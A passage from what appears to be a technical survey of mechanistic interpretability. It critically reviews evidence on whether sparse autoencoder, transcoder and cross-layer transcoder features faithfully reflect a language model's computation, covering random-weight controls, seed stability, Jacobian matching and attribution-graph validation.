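Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAE features can make sense and still be artefacts. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained parameters with random ones so the models had learned nothing. A language model then described what activated each feature, and the researchers scored each description by whether a language model could use it to recognise the tokens that activated the feature.

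In many settings, especially with larger models, the random models scored close to the trained models, and measures of reconstruction were often similar too. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and its features scored close to chance, so not everything would have passed the test.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and random layers preserve this sparsity. A feature that responds to one particular word can correctly describe a random model's activations. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs might be interpreting such a model faithfully. A good score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

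They did find a difference that the usual scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, this time Gemma-2-2B, and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the part that decides which features are active. In another, they fixed that part at random values and trained the directions. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the directions move only as far as their similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above.

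| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | not quoted here |
| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The causal editing score measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact without changing others. For example, a swap might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its output for the language spoken there remains French.

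The soft-frozen SAE performs almost as well as the trained one, or better, but it is not fully random. A similarity of 0.8 leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change, which gives training a lot of room to improve it. Fully frozen directions do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. But on a test of how well the best single feature predicts a labelled concept, even the fully frozen version matched the trained SAE at one sparsity level, where both scored 0.70. In a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, some will track any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

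### When the true features are recoverable

To test whether SAEs find the true features, the same team also built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The TopK SAE recovered 43%.

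When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other SAEs recovered almost none, despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the failure lay in the training. However, the conditions were harsh, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is more crowded than the 80 to 320 in 2,304 dimensions that the team used for Gemma.

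Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ features from one fixed dictionary, whose directions are distinct enough for the features to be read back. They prove that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

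A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the features and whose loss is only within a constant factor of the best possible. Such an SAE still recovers the most common features if it has a suitable cap on active features and each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. The guarantee applies to a feature if it is common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. The theorem doesn't give the exact threshold, so we can't use it to certify any particular feature in a real SAE.

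Penguins never occur without birds, so the example above breaks the second theorem's condition. Peng and colleagues have a third theorem for such hierarchies, which applies if the example is changed so that "penguin" is sometimes stronger than "bird", as in $u + 2v$. The merged dictionary would have to rebuild this as $2(u + v) - u$, but an SAE cannot use a negative amount of a feature. The true dictionary needs only positive amounts. With a cap of two active features and no penalty on their strength, the objective now favours a dictionary whose features are active in the right places. The direction of "penguin" is still not fully determined, since $v$ minus some multiple of $u$ would work as well.

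Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with mostly 0% and never more than 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

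General features also reappeared. A single feature's ability to detect words beginning with "a" fell as the dictionary grew, then rose again in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's diagnosis that overly strict sparsity causes much of the problem.

These results count against the view that SAE features are arbitrary. They don't show that the shared features are the model's own, since the theorems assume that such features exist, and SAEs of different sizes can have the same error. It is also unclear how well the findings carry over from embedding models to the internal layers of models that generate text.

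### Training on the model's own text

If the objective is sound but the data are wrong, changing the data should help. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs are unstable because they train on text unfamiliar to the model. They had each model generate text from only the start-of-document marker, then trained TopK SAEs on that text.

For Pythia-2.8B, training SAEs on the model's own text gave more stable features than training them on collections of instructions and answers. Two SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their features in the first case and 13 to 22% in the second. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the advantage almost vanished against two of the three instruction collections. The model's own text compared less well with ordinary web text. Across five other models, it never gave the most stable features, and for Llama 3.1 8B the shared proportion was 9%,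 compared with 9 to 11% for web text. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what the models know.

They also counted "fake features", which they define as features often active on random sequences of tokens. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these than SAEs trained on web text in five of seven models, and were better at supplying information for classification tasks.

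This repair addresses the third premise, that the property holds on the inputs where people use the explanation, but not the fourth. Penguins are still birds in text that a model writes, so the merged feature would still have the lower loss.

### Choosing features to act on

Most users of an SAE want a handful of features that matter for some behaviour. With tens of thousands of candidates, many will be associated with any behaviour by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical method called knockoffs to filter these out. For each feature, the method creates a synthetic counterpart that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the behaviour. It keeps the original feature only if that feature is sufficiently more useful than its counterpart for predicting the behaviour.

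Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. The test selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar describes these as genuine and the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't establish that. A feature that correctly represented the French language would fail because it says little about whether a review is positive. A feature could also pass without the model using it. The 10% target also relies on treating the features' activity as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation because the activity is often exactly zero.

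Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores of this kind cannot, in general, predict the effect of changing a feature. Ordinary prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which activations naturally vary, but an intervention may push activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally. The $2a + 3b$ example raised the same difficulty.

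One example from Guo and colleagues uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed that probability, while setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, but their overall results point the same way. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they compared ways of predicting whether zeroing a feature would raise or lower the answer's score. Predictions based on a feature's association with the output were right in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the activation.

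Some features clearly affect a model's behaviour, and there is a way to find them. He et al. identified features that were active while Qwen3 models refused harmful requests, and report that strengthening selected features steered the models towards refusing. This is better evidence than a low reconstruction error, because it shows that a feature's direction influences what the model does. It doesn't show that the direction is the model's own unit for refusal, since directions held close to random values did as well as trained ones in Korznikov et al.'s editing test.

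Intervening on a merged feature can work too, but strengthening it pushes the model towards several concepts at once, possibly in combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAEs often disappoints.

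## Imitating a layer: transcoders

Sparse autoencoders describe what an activation contains at one point in a model. To explain how a layer turns one activation into the next, researchers train transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input through a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, carried out the first thorough tests, using transcoders that imitate an MLP. If $x$ is the MLP's input, the strength of feature $i$ is

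$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature is active only when the input points far enough along its input direction, $e_i$. Each feature also has an output direction, $d_i$. The transcoder's output, $\mathrm{TC}(x)$, is the sum of these output directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength (plus a constant). The loss is

$$L(x) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

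The second term is the usual sparsity penalty. Dunefsky and colleagues call the first term "faithfulness loss", but it measures the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. Any network that gives the same outputs as the MLP has a faithfulness loss of zero, however it computes them. Their test of a finished transcoder doesn't check how it computes its outputs either. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Both measure what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Dunefsky and colleagues report that transcoders are about as unfaithful as SAEs by the second measure.

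The attraction of transcoders is that they simplify tracing. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, finding out how one feature affects another can involve thousands of neurons, and the answer holds only for the input at hand. With transcoders, the direct effect of feature $i$ in one layer on feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only the first factor depends on the input, so the second can be calculated once from the transcoders' weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used connections calculated this way to work out what one feature in GPT-2 responded to, without reading any of the text that activated it. The connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket, so they guessed, correctly, that the feature responded to semicolons in academic citations.

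The number $d_i \cdot e_j$ amounts to a claim about every input, including untested ones, so an odd set of features that may be harmless in an SAE can make a transcoder wrong about what causes what. The transcoder has to match the model's real activations after every layer, which limits these errors, but there is no intermediate state to compare within a layer.

Researchers sometimes infer a faithful mechanism from matching outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained 32 transcoders on an image generator and called them "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis" because the generator produced much the same images with all 32 in place. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured the faithfulness of its transcoders by the variance they explained, which was 92% for one image model and 98% for another. For the first model, it also reported that replacing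 every MLP left the top answer unchanged in 90% of cases. These are good results for imitation, but circuit analysis is about which features cause which, and a network can match another's output while computing it differently.

### A feature that memorises one example

Olah's toy model shows how this can happen. The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two units per input:

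$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data easily found the true units. Olah then repeated one example, $p$, which has a 1 in the first three places and zeros everywhere else. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder gained a new feature, which contributes

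$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(s\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $s$ and $b$ are positive numbers. This feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs also shifted, so that they stayed off when $p$ appeared. If the original layer had memorised $p$, the new feature would be a faithful description of it, but the layer treats $p$ like any other input.

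Such a feature needs both the repeated example and the sparsity penalty. Olah varied the two and found that their product determined whether the feature appeared, so a lot of one could make up for little of the other.

The arithmetic is simple if we set $s = 1$ and $b = 2$ and write down only the first three numbers. On $p$, the sum $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the memorising feature has strength 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1). The three true features, each at strength 1, output the same. The error is zero either way, but one active feature costs less than three. (It still costs less if the penalty takes into account that $p$ is longer than the true features' output directions, with 1.73 against 3.) The two accounts come apart on other inputs:

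| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the memorising feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Lowering the first input to 0.8 should change only the first output, but the memorising feature lowers all three. Anyone who took the transcoder as an explanation would conclude that the layer combines the three inputs, when it handles each one separately.

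Training does little to correct this because inputs close to $p$ hardly ever occur. If each input is non-zero a tenth of the time, for example, the first three all exceed 0.8 by chance in about one case in a million. The third premise therefore fails very close to an example that the transcoder gets exactly right.

Olah asks readers to give these results no more weight than preliminary experiments presented by a colleague at a lab meeting. They show that the objective can favour a false mechanism even for a very simple layer, but they do not show how often this happens in language models.

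### Matching responses as well as outputs

The memorising feature gives the right output on $p$ but responds wrongly when the input changes. A Jacobian is a table of such responses, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Each entry states how fast that output changes as that input changes. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{memorising}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

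They differ in six of the nine entries. To remove the memorising feature, Olah added a penalty for such differences to the loss, a method called Jacobian matching:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|^2$$

Calculating full Jacobians for a real model would take a lot of compute, so the method picks a random direction at each step and compares how the two networks respond to a small change in that direction. If the change raises only the first input, the layer's response is (1, 0, 0) and the memorising feature's is (1, 1, 1).

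Comparing Jacobians instead of weights is useful because different weights can compute the same function. Reordering a network's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither the network's function nor its Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term per active neuron, and each term combines that neuron's input and output weights. Over many inputs, the Jacobian therefore provides a lot of information about the layer's parts and which of them are active together.

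Even with Jacobian matching, the toy transcoder's features for the three inputs remained slightly rotated. Yet the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says the method "forces" a transcoder to learn a computational procedure more similar to the layer's. This is the same inference from the training objective to what the transcoder learns, though the objective is better.

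The claim is too strong, partly because a transcoder can game the new term. Olah describes features that are barely active but have large weights, which make their responses steep. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 9.99)$ is only 0.01 at $x = 1$, but its slope there is 10. A transcoder could use such features to correct its Jacobian on the training examples while barely increasing the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting active features helps significantly, and suggests that further terms could discourage this use of features.

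It may not be desirable for a transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian perfectly. Suppose a model in superposition spreads a feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature itself and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that copied the small components would be reproducing interference. Researchers should therefore aim for a better match but not a perfect one, and nobody knows how close it should be.

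Jacobian matching also cannot distinguish the two ways of computing $2a + 3b$ described earlier, because both respond identically to small changes. This matters less for a single MLP, which has only one round of non-linear units, than for a longer computation. Jacobian matching encourages faithfulness but does not guarantee it.

Ordinary transcoders train without this term, and their Jacobians can match the layer's poorly. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, an informal Anthropic update by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, compared transcoders of different sizes with a layer of an 18-layer language model, and the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. Part of the problem is structural, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes along at most 50 independent input directions.

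Lindsey and colleagues also give an example of a misleading mechanism in a real model. Their transcoders represented addition with features that worked like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. The lookup table can give the right answer for every sum it covers and still miss how the model adds. The researchers' proposed replacement combines a few active linear transformations. It matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better, but they describe the work as incomplete.

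### Imitating a layer whose parts are known

Measuring how far a transcoder's features are from a layer's real units requires knowing what those units are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made the units known in *Sparse Transformer* by training a small language model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is then exactly a sum of up to eight known directions. Most of the neurons are also easy to interpret. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

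They then trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, and gave both the correct number of features and the correct number of active features. These conditions are favourable because the true account is among the possible solutions and would have no error.

| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Error, as a share of the output's variance | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Average similarity to the true output directions | 0.709 | 0.465 |

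The transcoder did better on both measures, even when the researchers changed the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. They argue that an SAE can reach a low error with convenient but unfaithful features, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour and "cannot resort to such solutions".

The reported results are evidence against the second half of that explanation. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the measure is generous because it compares each true direction with the closest learned one. The transcoder accounted for 99% of the variance even though its output directions were, on average, far from the true ones. The experiment is good evidence that imitating a layer recovers its units better than rebuilding its output does, but a low error was not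 enough to recover them accurately.

In a second experiment, the same researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons and no limit on activity to imitate this layer. Its error was 0.078, which they call a faithful approximation. The typical neuron in the imitator drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One combined the original neurons for body parts and for expressions of time, among others. Some mixing was inevitable because the imitator had fewer neurons than the original layer, but this is still a clear case of a network closely matching a layer's outputs with different units.

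### Transcoder features and the model's own neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is a larger study of ordinary language models, whose true units are unknown. It compares the features of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models (1 to 27 billion parameters) with the models' own MLP neurons.

In these models, a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign goes with a different input direction, so the researchers count each neuron as two units. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same unit, with a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the analysis. In most of the transcoders, these features form a cluster separate from the rest, so the threshold isn't arbitrary.

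Neuron features are usually a minority of the dictionary, but they are active far more often than other features. Two thirds of the way through the models, they accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activity. They were usually less common in early layers. Many features that researchers found by training a transcoder were therefore close copies of units the model already had.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared Jacobians using a score that equals 1 when two Jacobians are identical apart from scale. By this measure, Olah's memorising feature scores 0.58 at $p$. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the MLP's own neurons gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' scores, so the limit on active features explains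 only part of the mismatch.

This test may favour neuron features, because an MLP's Jacobian is built from its neurons. A feature that correctly represents a concept spread over many neurons might score poorly by itself, particularly if superposition blurs the Jacobian, as Olah expects. But together, such features should still match a good part of the Jacobian, and the tested features matched little of it.

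### What changes with the random seed

As with SAEs, training a transcoder twice with different random seeds gives different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both runs:

| Size of dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
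| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger produced only slightly more than twice as many stable features. The largest dictionary had about 22,000, close to the 20,480 units that the layer's neurons provide. Neuron features made up more than three quarters of the stable features in the smallest dictionary and just under half in the largest.

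The features that weren't neuron features had also changed less in training. Their input directions had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, compared with nearly zero for neuron features. Some had hardly moved. This suggests that the objective did little to shape these directions and that their final values were partly accidental.

Starting every input direction near a neuron's raised the share of features whose input direction resembled a neuron's, this time with a similarity above 0.5, from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss faster. Two very different dictionaries therefore had the same loss, so we cannot use the loss to tell which one describes the layer.

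These findings do not fully hold for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own trained threshold for becoming active. In a pair with 262,000 features each, about 67,000 features appeared in both runs, but there were only about 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the stable features must have been something else. Most of their input directions had also moved well away from their starting values. This weakens Shabalin and Piotrowski's main claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, especially since most of the public transcoders they examined use JumpReLU. They acknowledge that they have not worked out what these other stable features are.

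### Good reconstruction, worse predictions

If much of what a transcoder learns has little to do with the model's computation, the model might work without it. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the few dozen most active neurons in each MLP and setting the rest to zero. This alone worked badly, so they trained a linear correction to the output. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the whole model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones.

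The corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence, while the usual transcoder objective covers only the layer's output. Still, it shows that ranking explanations by reconstruction error can give the opposite order to ranking them by their effect on predictions.

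Addition provides a more specific test. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing them cut the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of activation space, 63 of which closely match neurons on the output side. They removed the contributions of different groups from the layer's output:

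| Removed from the layer's output | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 neuron-like features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | no noticeable change |

The researchers regard the 24 other features as artefacts of incomplete training. Removing only these 24 had no effect, which supports this view. But removing all 87 features did far more damage than removing the 63 neuron-like ones, so the other 24 seem to matter once the neuron-like features are gone. Perhaps the model has enough spare capacity to compensate for losing either group alone.

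### What transcoders add

Transcoders are still useful, even if many of their features are copies of neurons. They reconstruct the layer's output better than a small set of neurons can, and they have features for specific concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the feature or neuron that best detected each one. For a public transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with none for neurons. But this advantage depends heavily on training, and the figure for a plain TopK transcoder on Qwen 3 4B was only 2.6%.

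Transcoders can also make neurons easier to understand. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer responded. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "teddy". A transcoder trained on the same layer had features that responded only to "red", and their directions were roughly combinations of a few neurons' directions. More generally, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but harder when weaker activations were included.

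Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar advantage in GPT-2. To complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to choose a later year. With fewer than 24 units kept in the relevant layer, transcoder features preserved this ability better than neurons did. The transcoder's performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, which raised the probability of every year about equally. Even the full transcoder did not quite match the original layer.

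Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the extra concepts that transcoders find. Their main experiments use only base models, which have not been trained as assistants, and mostly English text. They took only a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers at once. Their Jacobian tests cover only very small changes to the input, and they did not check whether transcoders and MLPs respond alike to the larger interventions that researchers use to steer a model.

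## Swapping in readable parts: replacement models

A transcoder covers one layer, but an answer usually depends on many. To follow a computation from prompt to output, researchers replace the MLPs in every layer with trained substitutes and leave the attention unchanged. They trace how features influence each other in this replacement model, then present the result as an explanation of the original. Šekrst and Geld point out that this explanation is first of the replacement model, and holds for the original only if the replacement model is faithful to it.

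### Building a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads the activation at one layer, like an ordinary transcoder feature, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers, with a separate output direction for each. If $z_{k,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ in layer $k$, and $d_{k,i\to\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, the estimated MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

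$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} \sum_i z_{k,i}\, d_{k,i\to\ell}$$

The loss adds up the squared errors of these estimates over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

In training, the CLT always receives the original model's activations. In the replacement model, it receives activations that its own earlier mistakes have already altered, so errors can build up. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, yet its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The test was fairly hard, because it covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

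### Corrections for a single prompt

A replacement model that gives a different output from the original half the time can't explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record how far off the CLT's estimate is at every layer and token, and add the difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and some rescaling factors at their values from that run. All activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

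These corrections also simplify the tracing, because the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. Researchers draw each contribution as an arrow in an attribution graph, then prune the graph until a person can read it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour than it did before.

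The exact match is not evidence that the CLT is right, because the error terms produce it however bad the CLT is. Take the model that computes $2a + 3b$, and suppose the stand-in is "4a". When $a = b = 1$, the model gives 5 and the stand-in gives 4, so the error term is 1 and the corrected output is 5. A stand-in of "100a" with an error term of −95 would match just as well. The error term stays fixed when the inputs change, so if $b$ rises to 2, the model gives 8 but the corrected "4a" still gives 5. Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs on a prompt does not guarantee matching mechanisms.

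Error terms are useful for showing how much a graph leaves unexplained. *DifFRACT*, the study that traced circuits in an image generator, measured this for 86 features. Earlier features supplied 84% of the quantity to be explained for features on the text side of the generator, but only 46% for those on the image side, where error terms supplied 30%. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt in which someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

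Because attention is held fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word, and no error term reveals this omission. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not that the model attended to that name because "Aunt" came before it.

### From the graph to the original

An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) treat their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses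 Texas. To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Šekrst and Geld accept this as a partly independent check. The features come from the transcoder, but the result comes from the original model, so a substitute that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

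How much the check shows depends on how it is done. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of features together, try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero changes too little. Some predictions can't fail, because the method holds part of the model fixed in a way that forces a feature's direct effects to agree with the graph. The real test is whether the indirect effects agree too. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, but it may not lower C. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's actual output. They also say that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from that quarter.

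Ameisen and colleagues ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. *DifFRACT* reports average correlations of 0.68 for image features and 0.55 for text features in a similar test. That test used the original generator, because results from the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition.

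A stricter test is to make the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compare how the disturbance spreads. One layer later, the directions of the two disturbances had a similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs reconstructed activations better, but their disturbances matched the original's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that holding the rescaling factors fixed explains the errors in size. Even so, the match in direction got slightly worse as the score on the objective improved, which is the opposite of what the argument from the objective would imply.

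### Swapping layers back and forth

The objective can require more than low reconstruction error. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied a model that another developer had fine-tuned to write long chains of thought. They built a replacement for it from the MLPs the model had before fine-tuning, and added a small transcoder at each layer to supply the difference.

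Their objective penalizes errors in the activations and in the final output. It also includes a bridging loss, which takes the activation from one model partway through, feeds it into the remaining layers of the other, and checks the output. Let $h_\ell$ and $\hat{h}_\ell$ be the activations of the original and the replacement after layer $\ell$, let $M_{>\ell}$ and $\hat{M}_{>\ell}$ be their remaining layers, and let $y$ be the original's next-token probabilities. The bridging loss is

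$$\sum_\ell \Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(y,\, M_{>\ell}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(y,\, \hat{M}_{>\ell}(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

where KL is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

When Hu and colleagues trained without this term, the error in the activations stayed low, but the output became much less accurate when they mixed layers from the two models. Accuracy fell most when they replaced only the final layers. This is probably because squared error weights misses in every direction equally, while later layers are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. A replacement model's late layers can also learn to correct errors from its early layers, which makes them work badly with the original's activations.

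With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always did less damage than replacing all of them. One claim from the resulting graphs also held up in the original model. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the added features. Removing these features from the replacement shortened its responses by more than half, and suppressing them in the original shortened its responses too, with only a slight loss of accuracy. The bridging loss thus makes the two models' layers more interchangeable, but it does not check how a layer arrives at its output.

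### A network that takes two steps

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a further problem with CLTs. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The CLT merged them into features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the CLT's graph does not show this. If the features also reinforce each other in the original model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

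Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, looked for this failure in a network whose workings they had set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, so there are 16 possible inputs. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
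$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is 1, and in the reverse case $f$ is 1. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron, which combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Two true XORs give $2 - 1 = 1$. With only one, the result is 0.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight first-layer features, and no second-layer feature was ever active. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false.

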